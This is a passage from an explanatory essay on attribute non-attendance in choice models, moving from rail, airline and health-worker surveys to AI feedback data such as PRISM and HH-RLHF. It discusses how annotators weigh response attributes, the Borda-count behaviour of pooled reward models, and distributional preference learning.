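where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The exponential is always positive, so nobody prefers a higher fare. When $\mu_k + \sigma_k z$ is very negative, the weight is almost zero, and when it is large, the weight is enormous. One lognormal curve can therefore hold many people who hardly care and a few who care intensely. For the commuters' fare weights, the estimates imply a median of −3.5 per pound and a mean of −12.7. For the average length of delays, they imply that about 17% of commuters had a weight smaller than 0.01 per minute. A delay ten minutes longer would shift an otherwise even choice between two trips to 52.5% against 47.5% at most, which ten questions could not distinguish from indifference.

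The lognormal never actually reaches zero, though. The last of the five models therefore combines it with the attendance patterns:

$$L_n = \sum_a \pi_a \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_{nt} \mid a_1\beta_1, \dots, a_K\beta_K)\, f(\beta \mid \Omega)\, d\beta.$$

A commuter's weight on an attribute can now be exactly zero, very small or large. When Hess and colleagues fitted this model, the estimated shares of commuters who ignored fare, travel time, crowding and the frequency of delays all fell to zero. The share was still 48% for the average length of delays and 60% for the text-message service. The 48% estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

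The combined model estimated that no commuters ignored the fare because its lognormal curve could account for the least interested commuters without a separate group at zero. Some commuters may still have ignored it. The model estimated that about 10% of commuters had a fare weight smaller than 0.5 per pound. Given two trips that differed only by 50p, these people would choose the cheaper one at most 56% of the time.

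### Wifi, rebooking and refunds

The other two surveys give a less extreme result. In one, also from early 2010, 996 British rail commuters each chose eight times between three trips that differed in travel time, fare, rebooking flexibility, and whether they offered a guaranteed seat or free wifi. In the other, from 2009, the Latin American airline LAN asked 915 people to choose ten times between three flights. These differed in fare, frequent-flyer benefits, seat reservation, the right to change the booking before departure or after the outbound flight, and refunds for unused tickets.

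| Survey | Attribute | Ignored, zero-class model | Ignored, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Frequency of delays | 74% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Average delay | 81% | 48% |
| Rail and bus | Text-message service | 76% | 60% |
| Rail | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
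| Rail | Guaranteed seat | 37% | 19% |
| Rail | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Rail | Ticket flexibility | 91% | 82% |
| Airline | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline | Frequent-flyer benefits | 64% | 47% |
| Airline | Standard seat reservation | 13% | 0% |
| Airline | Preferential seat reservation | 44% | 38% |
| Airline | Changes before departure | 43% | 25% |
| Airline | Changes after outbound flight | 47% | 30% |
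| Airline | Refund for unused ticket | 81% | 72% |

Every non-attendance rate falls, but for wifi, ticket flexibility and refunds, most of the apparent non-attendance remains. The two-value model supports this for wifi and flexibility. It put 92% of rail commuters at a weight of 0.02 on wifi and 87% at a weight of 0.16 on flexibility. Neither weight differs reliably from zero, although the model does not force the low weight towards zero. Most commuters in 2010 plausibly had no use for wifi on a train.

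The zero-class model can give odd estimates. In that model, the 9% of commuters who attended to ticket flexibility had a negative weight on it, which implies they would pay to lose the right to rebook. In the combined model, 18% attend to flexibility and value it positively. This result is more sensible partly because the lognormal distribution allows only positive weights.

Hess and colleagues compared the five models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to all the choices in the sample. Values closer to zero are better. An extra parameter that captures nothing real still raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average, so only gains well above that count as evidence. The number of parameters is in brackets.

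| Model | Rail and bus | Rail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −3,700 (8) | −6,289 (7) | −7,484 (9) |
| Zero-class | −3,162 (14) | −5,462 (12) | −6,875 (16) |
| Two-value | −3,055 (20) | −5,329 (17) | −6,738 (23) |
| Mixed logit | −2,996 (14) | −5,296 (12) | −6,733 (16) |
| Combined | −2,986 (16) | −5,250 (17) | −6,682 (22) |

The fairest comparison is between the zero-class model and mixed logit, which have the same number of parameters in each survey. Mixed logit does better by 142 to 165 units. If a modeller can represent either zeros or a spread of weights but not both, the spread is clearly more useful.

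But adding zero classes to the mixed logit did improve the log-likelihood, by 10 units in the rail and bus survey, 46 in the rail survey and 51 in the airline survey, for between two and six extra parameters. These gains are too large to be due to chance. They could arise because some people really ignore attributes, or because the weights don't follow a lognormal distribution. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution must affect the share at zero, and that their combined model may still classify some low weights as zeros.

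True zeros are also probably more common for some attributes than for others. Hess (2014) argues in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* that people can be entirely indifferent to a feature that is either present or absent, such as wifi. Indifference to a fare or a travel time is less plausible, because a large enough difference would sway almost anyone. In his survey of 916 rail travellers, fares were within 15% of the fare for a recent trip, so someone who appears to ignore the fare may only be ignoring small changes in it.

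Hess also asked these travellers whether they had ignored the seat guarantee, the wifi or the ticket flexibility. About 66% said they had ignored the wifi. Their estimated weight on it was 0.20, significantly different from zero, compared with 1.01 for everyone else. Estimating separate weights for people who said they had ignored a feature raised the log-likelihood by 220 units, and setting those weights to zero raised it by 195. A weight of zero was therefore inaccurate for these travellers as a group, but it captured most of the difference between them and the others.

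### Dividing by a fare weight of zero

The formula for willingness to pay for a faster train divides a commuter's travel time weight by her fare weight. If her fare weight is zero, the formula gives an infinite amount, and if she ignores travel time as well, it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Averaging everyone's weights before dividing avoids the problem, but the result is a ratio of averages, not the average of what people would pay.

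Hess and colleagues left people with a fare weight of zero out of the calculation, because their value of travel time would be infinite, but kept people who ignored travel time, whose value is zero. This pulls the average down. For the 996 rail commuters, with a £40 fare, an hour of travel time is worth £8.55 in the plain logit, £5.96 in the zero-class model, £20.17 in the two-value model, £22.94 in the mixed logit and £13.23 in the combined model.

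The lognormal rules out fare weights of zero but allows weights close to zero, and dividing by these produces enormous valuations for a few people. The mixed logit's estimates imply that the median commuter would pay about £9 to save an hour, far below the mean of £22.94. A transport ministry that used the mean to justify a faster line would rely heavily on the commuters whose fare weights the survey measured worst. Hess and colleagues doubt that people ignore cost at all in real life. They suspect that hypothetical surveys produce this behaviour, in which case respondents who ignore cost should not count towards a valuation.

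### Tests on other data

Eight years later, Hancock and Hess (2021) reanalysed the 368 commuters' choices in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*. They used the logarithm of the fare, since an extra pound matters more on a cheap ticket than on an expensive one, and distinguished a free delay-warning service from a charged one. With these changes, the plain logit's log-likelihood rose from −3,700 to −3,367, and the zero-class model's estimate of the share who ignored the fare fell from 44% to 37%. The earlier estimate may have been higher partly because the model assumed that an extra pound matters equally at every fare.

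They then tried model averaging. They fitted 128 logits to the whole sample, one for each combination of attributes a person might consider, then kept all the weights fixed while estimating how much each logit should contribute. The implied share of people ignoring each attribute was zero for fare, travel time, crowding and the frequency of delays, 13% for the average delay, and 24% for the free warning service.

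These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method might miss real non-attendance, as Hancock and Hess concede. Each of the 128 logits is fitted to all the commuters at once, so its weights are already averages over people who care and people who don't. The averaged model also fits the choices barely better than the plain logit and about 300 units worse than the zero-class model, so it misses most of the differences between the commuters, whatever their cause. The method did find non-attendance in other data, however. Among 2,358 Swedes who traded salary against commuting time for themselves and their partners, it implied that 32% ignored their partner's salary, close to the zero-class model's 29%.

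Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, ran the comparison in a different field. Their respondents included 202 health extension workers, who provide basic care in their communities. Each answered seven questions, choosing one of two jobs or their present one. The zero-class model implied that all of them ignored salary, 83% ignored workload, 72% the chance to improve people's health, 70% the quality of the facility, 48% training and 22% the style of management. In the combined model, 68% still ignored workload, and nobody ignored any other attribute. The combined model had six more parameters and fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −1,170 against −1,249.

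The estimated weights suggest that the fall from 100% to zero is not a complete refutation. Arora and colleagues modeled the weight on facility quality as normally distributed across workers, with a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Taken literally, this means that 38% of the workers preferred a workplace with unreliable electricity and missing supplies. It seems more likely that many of them cared little about facility quality and that the normal distribution spread their weights to both sides of zero.

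The model used a lognormal distribution for the weight workers put on a salary 20% above average instead of 20% below it. Its estimates imply that about three quarters of the workers had a weight below 0.1. The workers also seemed to prefer a below-average salary to an average one, and Arora and colleagues suspect that some misread the question. Whatever the reason, by these estimates most of the workers counted as not ignoring salary barely responded to a large raise.

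*Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* uses a grid of possible weights instead of assuming a normal or lognormal distribution. It estimates both the position of the grid points and the share of people at each. The data come from a travel survey in the San Francisco Bay Area. With two possible weights for each kind of travel time, people appeared to be either insensitive or extremely sensitive, as Hess and colleagues would predict. With four, which made 2,048 classes, many moderate weights appeared between the extremes.

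In that larger model, about 23% of people ignored waiting time, and no one ignored any other kind of travel time. A group of about the same size, perhaps including some of the same people, valued an hour inside a vehicle at only 80 cents. The paper counts this group as attending to in-vehicle time because their weight on it differs reliably from zero. That may be statistically right, but 80 cents an hour is effectively zero for most practical purposes.

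Without the restriction that nobody prefers longer waits, the estimated value of shorter waits for the 23% who ignored waiting changed to −$2 an hour, as if they would pay a little to wait longer. This estimate also differed reliably from zero. The model also gave everyone with the same income the same weight on cost, so it could not have found anyone who ignored cost, the attribute that matters most for willingness to pay.

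Some later evidence still supports including non-attendance in models. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2022), in *When Zeros Count*, compared models with non-attendance, with varying weights and with both across ten applications. They found non-attendance in a variety of settings, and models that left it out often fit worse, both on the data used to estimate them and on new data. They also warn of an error in the opposite direction. Where some people like a feature and others dislike it, a model without non-attendance may underestimate how strongly they disagree, because people who ignore the feature pull the estimated distribution of weights towards zero.

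However, a model that fits better doesn't necessarily forecast better. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) tested mixed logit and latent-class models on trips recorded by GPS and on choices between COVID-19 vaccines. Neither type predicted new people's choices better than simpler models did. Much of the gain in log-likelihood comes from accounting for the fact that the same person tends to choose in the same way each time, which doesn't help predict the choices of someone whose earlier choices the modeller hasn't seen.

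Suppose half of all commuters pick the cheaper of two trips 90% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time. For a new commuter, a model that includes both groups predicts a 70% chance of the cheaper trip, and so does a model that uses only the average. If she then picks the cheaper trip nine times out of ten, she almost certainly belongs to the first group, and the two-group model's prediction for her next choice rises to 89%. Hess and van Cranenburgh found an advantage in forecasting only when the model used earlier choices by the same people.

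## AI users in the PRISM dataset: what they say matters and what they reward

It is harder to find out whether people judging AI responses ignore accuracy or style, because nobody sets those attributes the way a researcher sets the fare in a travel survey. No published study seems to fit a model with weights of exactly zero to annotators of AI responses, so the evidence is indirect. The most useful source is PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, because its participants said which attributes mattered to them, rated real responses and then explained their choices.

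### Three sets of questions about the same attributes

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from an online work platform in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before talking to any chatbot, the participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important eight attributes of AI responses were to them.

Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on seven of the eight attributes, and how important each had been in choosing it. (The eighth was personalisation, which none of the models offered.) They could mark an attribute "N/A" if it was irrelevant.

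Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report the average importance ratings and how often participants marked an attribute N/A as a reason for their choice:

| Attribute | Average importance | N/A, any topic | N/A, values | N/A, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
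| Well written | 86.8 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Safe | 80.5 | 11.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.0% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Creative | 69.8 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 21.4% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

The N/A answers are the closest PRISM comes to survey respondents reporting that they ignored an attribute, but they seem to depend more on the topic than on the person. Participants marked "reflects my values" N/A in 21.4% of conversations on any topic and 4.8% of conversations about values, and most of them took part in both kinds. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe probably has no values to consider in the response, unlike a commuter who ignores a fare she was shown. Chen and colleagues treat N/A answers as missing data, so their results don't show whether attributes marked N/A still affected the ratings.

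### Stated importance and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues tested whether people reward the attributes they call important. They used 29,347 opening answers, rated by 1,396 participants, and computed twelve features from the text of each. Seven of the features were meant to capture the seven attributes in the table. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". Their model of the rating that participant $i$ gave to answer $j$ in conversation $c$ is

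$$s_{icj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_{cjk} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{icj}.$$

This is a linear regression, not a logit, because participants rated answers instead of picking a winner, but $\beta_k$ is still the average weight on feature $k$. $\alpha_c$ gives each conversation its own baseline, so the model only compares answers to the same message. The controls account for which language model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. $S_{ik}$ is the importance the participant gave attribute $k$, measured relative to her own average because many people rate almost everything as important. If people reward what they call important, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

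Averaged across the seven attributes, $\gamma$ was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), which is not distinguishable from zero. When an attribute's importance was one standard deviation higher, each standard deviation of the matching feature went with an extra 0.09 rating points. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, although the survey never asked about length. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points, and phrases urging caution had almost no effect (0.05).

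The features are too crude to show that people don't know what they want, or that most of them ignore safety. The one for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalized words, and the one for "safe" counts phrases such as "consult a" or "please be careful". Chen and colleagues compared the features with participants' own ratings of their favourite answers. They found almost no association between caution phrases and how safe participants thought an answer was, or between numbers and capitalized words and how factual it seemed. Participants did rate longer answers as more factual.

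Chen and colleagues then replaced each text feature with other participants' average opinion of how well the model that wrote the answer performed on that attribute. With both kinds of measure in the same regression, the estimates of $\gamma$ were:

| Attribute | Text feature | $\gamma$, text feature | $\gamma$, others' opinion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 1.50 |
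| Well written | Few broken-off or repetitive passages | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | Phrases urging caution | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalized words | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creative | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.10 | 0.17 |
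| Average | | 0.00 | 0.85 |

None of the text-feature estimates differs reliably from zero. In the last column, the estimates for all but the bottom two attributes are at least two standard errors above zero. For example, people who cared more about good writing gave higher ratings to models that others considered well written. For creativity and personal values, stated importance predicted little under either measure. Other people's opinions may be a poor predictor of whether an answer reflects a particular person's values.

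The better result might only show that participants rewarded good models. Models they considered factual also tended to be the ones they considered helpful and well written, and the seven opinion scores have an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. But matching each stated priority with the score for a *different* attribute gave an average $\gamma$ of −0.06, so the link does seem to be specific to the attribute. Chen and colleagues planned the test with text features before fitting any models of the ratings, but they added the comparison of measures later, so the comparison deserves somewhat less confidence.

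### A badly measured attribute looks like an ignored one

This problem hardly arises for the rail commuters, because the model uses the fare they saw. With AI responses, poor measurement can make an annotator who considers an attribute appear to ignore it and care about something else.

Suppose an annotator raises her rating by 3 points for each standard deviation of accuracy and doesn't care about length. The analyst can't observe accuracy and uses a text feature that has a correlation of only 0.1 with it. Longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5. If the feature's errors have nothing to do with length, a regression on the feature and length will give expected weights of

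$$\beta_{\text{feature}} = 3 \times \frac{0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.05}{1 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.23, \qquad \beta_{\text{length}} = 3 \times \frac{0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.05}{1 - 0.05^2} \approx 1.49.$$

The 0.05 is the correlation between the feature and length. The analyst would conclude that she likes long responses and barely cares about accuracy, and both conclusions would be wrong. More data would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

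For this reason, PRISM can't show whether AI users know their own preferences less well than travellers do. In Hess's rail survey, people who said they had ignored the wifi gave it about a fifth of the weight that others did, so their reports were informative but not literally true. The near-zero result for text features in PRISM looks much worse, but it depends on the quality of the features as well as on how well people know their own preferences. The questions also differed, because Hess asked people what they had ignored in choices they had just made, while the PRISM survey asked what matters in general, before people had seen any responses.

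Participants' reasons for particular choices don't solve this problem. The reasons closely tracked how well participants thought the answer had done on the same attribute, but were almost unrelated to measured features. "I chose it because it was factual" may mean little more than "I liked it, and it seemed factual". Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Preferences* that guessing the reason from the choice can also go wrong. In one of their examples, a user typed a sentence of nonsense words and both responses asked for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer, more detailed response, but explained the choice by tone, writing that the shorter one seemed "a little snarky".

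More concrete statements were better predictors of what participants rewarded. Some participants wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter or longer answers, and those who asked for shorter ones in other conversations gave length less weight. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would have a weight on length of around zero, and would look like someone who ignores length despite having a clear opinion about it. Chen and colleagues' rules for detecting these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

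### How much people differ

The regression above gives the same weights to everyone with the same stated priorities. To measure how much individuals differ, Chen and colleagues also gave each participant a separate weight on a feature, drawn from a normal distribution, as in a mixed logit. They let the weight vary between conversations too. People differed reliably on five of the twelve features, and the table shows four of them. The last column is the share of people whose weight would have the opposite sign from the average if weights followed a normal distribution.

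| Feature | Average weight (rating points) | Standard deviation between people | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 4.39 | 10% |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 1.97 | 16% |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | 3.43 | 27% |
| Few broken-off or repetitive passages | 1.58 | 2.72 | 28% |

Some people plausibly prefer short answers or dislike lists, but it is much harder to believe that 28% of participants prefer text that repeats itself or breaks off mid-sentence. More likely, many of them hardly noticed these flaws or didn't mind them, and the negative weights come from the assumption that weights follow a normal curve, as they probably did for the Ethiopian health workers. This is perhaps the best hint of non-attendance in PRISM, but it is only a hint because the model has no group with a weight of zero.

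PRISM also can't be used to identify which participants had low weights. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half. Simulations with the estimated amount of real variation between people gave correlations about as low, so the variation may well be real even though no individual's weights can be estimated reliably. The weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people.

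Knowing about the individual therefore hardly helped predict ratings. A model with one set of weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities didn't improve this, nor did estimating weights from each person's other conversations. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model shared by everyone gained 1.11. The answers came from 2023 models instructed to stay under about 50 words, so the large effect of length in particular may not apply to the much longer responses of current models.

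*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when 530 of the PRISM participants returned two years later to compare four models blind. One model, the pooled version, had been fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together. Another, the individual version, learned a separate representation of each participant from their own ratings. Participants preferred the individual version's opening answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled version's 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. On a 100-point scale, the individual version scored 5.8 points above the original model but only 1.5 above the pooled version. Participants' stated wishes had barely changed, and 92% agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still described what they wanted. Evidently, even when people's wishes are stable, a few dozen ratings may not contain enough information to act on them.

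### Features found in the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived attributes from the data, whereas Chen and colleagues had to choose theirs in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues represented the difference between two responses as a list of numbers, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct that list from about four active features out of a possible 32. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a logistic regression to estimate how it affected people's choices between responses of equal length. Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

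People's preferences depended heavily on the dataset. An informal tone made a response more likely to be preferred on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, but less likely in PRISM. In PRISM, declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, but stating definite opinions also lowered it, by 8 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. A weight estimated from those prompts would poorly predict what the same annotators think of sustainability when they ask about it.

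Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much annotators differ. They differed most over the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The weight on this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, almost twice that of any other feature. Annotators on the whole preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If the 18% comes from a normal distribution of weights, about 12% of annotators had a weight between −0.1 and 0.1, and for them a typical difference in formatting would turn a 50–50 choice into 52.5–47.5 at most. We can't tell from the model whether any of these people ignored formatting altogether. Learning each annotator's own weight on this feature improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations, a modest gain but larger than the one from personal information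 in PRISM.

These datasets can't reveal how much weight anyone gives an attribute that doesn't vary. If both responses in every pair are equally safe, the difference in safety is zero, so safety has no effect on the choice whether its weight is 3 or zero. Similarly, Bell and colleagues note that people writing about AI in general often raised safety and fairness, whereas annotators explaining particular choices in another dataset mostly wrote about whether the response answered the question directly. When models rarely produce anything dangerous, annotators have few chances to reward safety, and a reward model fitted to their choices may give safety little weight.

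Neither study measures accuracy, the attribute that some annotators ignore in the three-group example. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of the text was unlikely to capture whether an answer was correct. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words, which doesn't measure accuracy either, since false statements contain numbers too. So we know very little about how many people fail to check the facts, although we know a fair amount about how they differ over lists and length.

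### Inconsistent annotators and consistent ones who ignore something

People may also give ratings that don't reflect any lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that one PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Across 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by one person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time.

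Inconsistency of this kind is different from ignoring an attribute. An annotator who never considers accuracy may still be perfectly consistent. If she chooses one of two responses with probability $p$, she will make the same choice on two occasions with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In the three-group example, when an accurate plain response is paired with an inaccurate polished one, annotators who consider only accuracy would agree with themselves 91% of the time, those who weigh both attributes 79%, and those who consider only style 61%. The last group is the least consistent because its weight on style is only 1. If that weight were 3, its members would also agree with themselves 91% of the time, while still ignoring accuracy.

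Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove a group with mild preferences and keep one that ignores the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

The paper's most striking result concerns a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The paper reports that removing the more inconsistent half of the annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. In an appendix, it describes repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts using only the more consistent half, and for 11 using only the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, or how many verdicts would flip if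 a random half were removed.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}.$$

An annotator who judged prompts only by their theme would give every prompt about privacy the same rating, so her ratio would be zero. Another might judge only by whether the user seems to mean harm. If harmful intent is equally common in every theme, her ratings would vary as much within a theme as across all of them. Her ratio would be about 1, the same as for someone who rates at random, even though she applies her standard perfectly. The filter would keep the annotator who ignores intent and remove the one who ignores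 theme. Some verdicts may therefore have flipped because the remaining annotators consider different attributes from those removed, rather than because the filter removed noise.

### What a direct test would need

The closest existing models of inattentive annotators concern inattention to everything at once. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator judges a comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates a similar attentiveness level for each user, in order to filter out casual ones. If a careful annotator would prefer a response with probability $p$, the observed probability is

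$$\eta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Like a reliability parameter, $\eta$ can't represent an annotator who ignores only one attribute. In the three-group example, carelessness could lower the figure for annotators who weigh both attributes from 0.88 to 0.5, but not to 0.27, the figure for those who consider only style.

A better test would control the attributes, as a choice experiment does. *PrefPalette* (2025), a paper on personalised preference models, already describes part of the method. It uses a large language model to rewrite texts so that they differ mainly in one attribute, then trains smaller models to measure that attribute in new text. Researchers could show annotators pairs like these, with one version accurate and the other containing an error. Someone with a weight of 3 on accuracy would have a 99% chance of choosing the accurate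 version at least eight times out of ten, compared with about 5% for someone who ignores accuracy. Ten such pairs per person would identify most people who ignore accuracy entirely, but it would still be hard to tell them apart from people who care about it only a little.

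## Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset: what a pooled reward model learns

Ordinary labels don't show which attributes an annotator ignored. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the instructions partly show this, because Anthropic asked for some labels on helpfulness and others on harm. Fitting one reward model to both is something like fitting it to a crowd in which some people ignore harm and others ignore helpfulness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the dataset to study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context includes an annotator's identity and her choice of which attributes to consider.

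### Two sets of instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counts as the rejected one in training. The core of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

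Anthropic also told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but its researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. This is a rare sign of annotators overlooking accuracy, although they may have noticed the dead links and liked the rest of the response better.

A reward model trained on only one kind of label, helpfulness or harmlessness, did worse than chance at predicting the other. This can occur even if the people who judged helpfulness had no preference for harm. Refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful, so someone who judges helpfulness and gives harm no weight will still tend to pick the more harmful response.

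Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels predicted both fairly well, and the larger models handled the mixture best. Anthropic's researchers suggest that such a model may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the response accordingly. It can do this because a request for a recipe looks very different from a request for a weapon.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had the same problem. The prompts revealed the context they wanted to hide, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite objective. On the original objective, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers. The experiments below therefore use a dataset altered to make pooling difficult, and they probably exaggerate the damage that pooling does in the original HH-RLHF dataset.

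### A reward model as a voting rule

Fix a prompt and a finite set of $m$ possible responses. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of labels that would favour $y$ over $y'$ if everyone in the population compared them, with ties counted as half. The Borda score of a response is its average share against a randomly drawn response:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y').$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century advocate of the voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled Bradley–Terry fit $\hat r$ satisfies $\hat r(y) > \hat r(y')$ exactly when $\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$.

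The proof is short. Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average, over all rivals $z$, of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. At the minimum this average is zero for every response, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

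The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, so changing one response's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others about rewards that are weighted sums of features. In some populations, the best-fitting reward of this kind ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers.

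Even when the assumptions hold, a response's rank depends on which rivals happen to be in the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three responses and annotators who always choose what they like better:

| Response | Utility to annotators | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

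In each pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. The pooled model nonetheless ranks B first, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. Without C in the set, the model would rank A first.

Halpern and colleagues read Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, so that a response nobody minds does better than a divisive one. That may be what a developer wants from a chatbot, but critics say it favours blandness. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. An annotator who wants a particular response to win can mark its strongest rival down in every comparison, whatever she thinks of the rival.

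### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to detect hidden context from the labels alone. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

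where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that half the annotators love and half hate may have the same mean as one that everybody finds mediocre. The labels can still distinguish them, because the divisive response wins about half of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, so its estimated $s$ is large. Another version of DPL drops the normal curve and estimates a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

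To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores across responses}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average variance within a response}}.$$

If hidden context has no effect, $r^2$ is 1. The normal version gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mix of objectives in the combined data without any information about which instruction each label followed.

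A single $r^2$ is harder to interpret. The ten-score version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels, the same value the normal version gave for the mixture, so a developer with only one dataset wouldn't know what to conclude. DPL also has no separate term for noise, so an annotator who answers inconsistently widens the distributions in much the same way as two annotators who consistently disagree.

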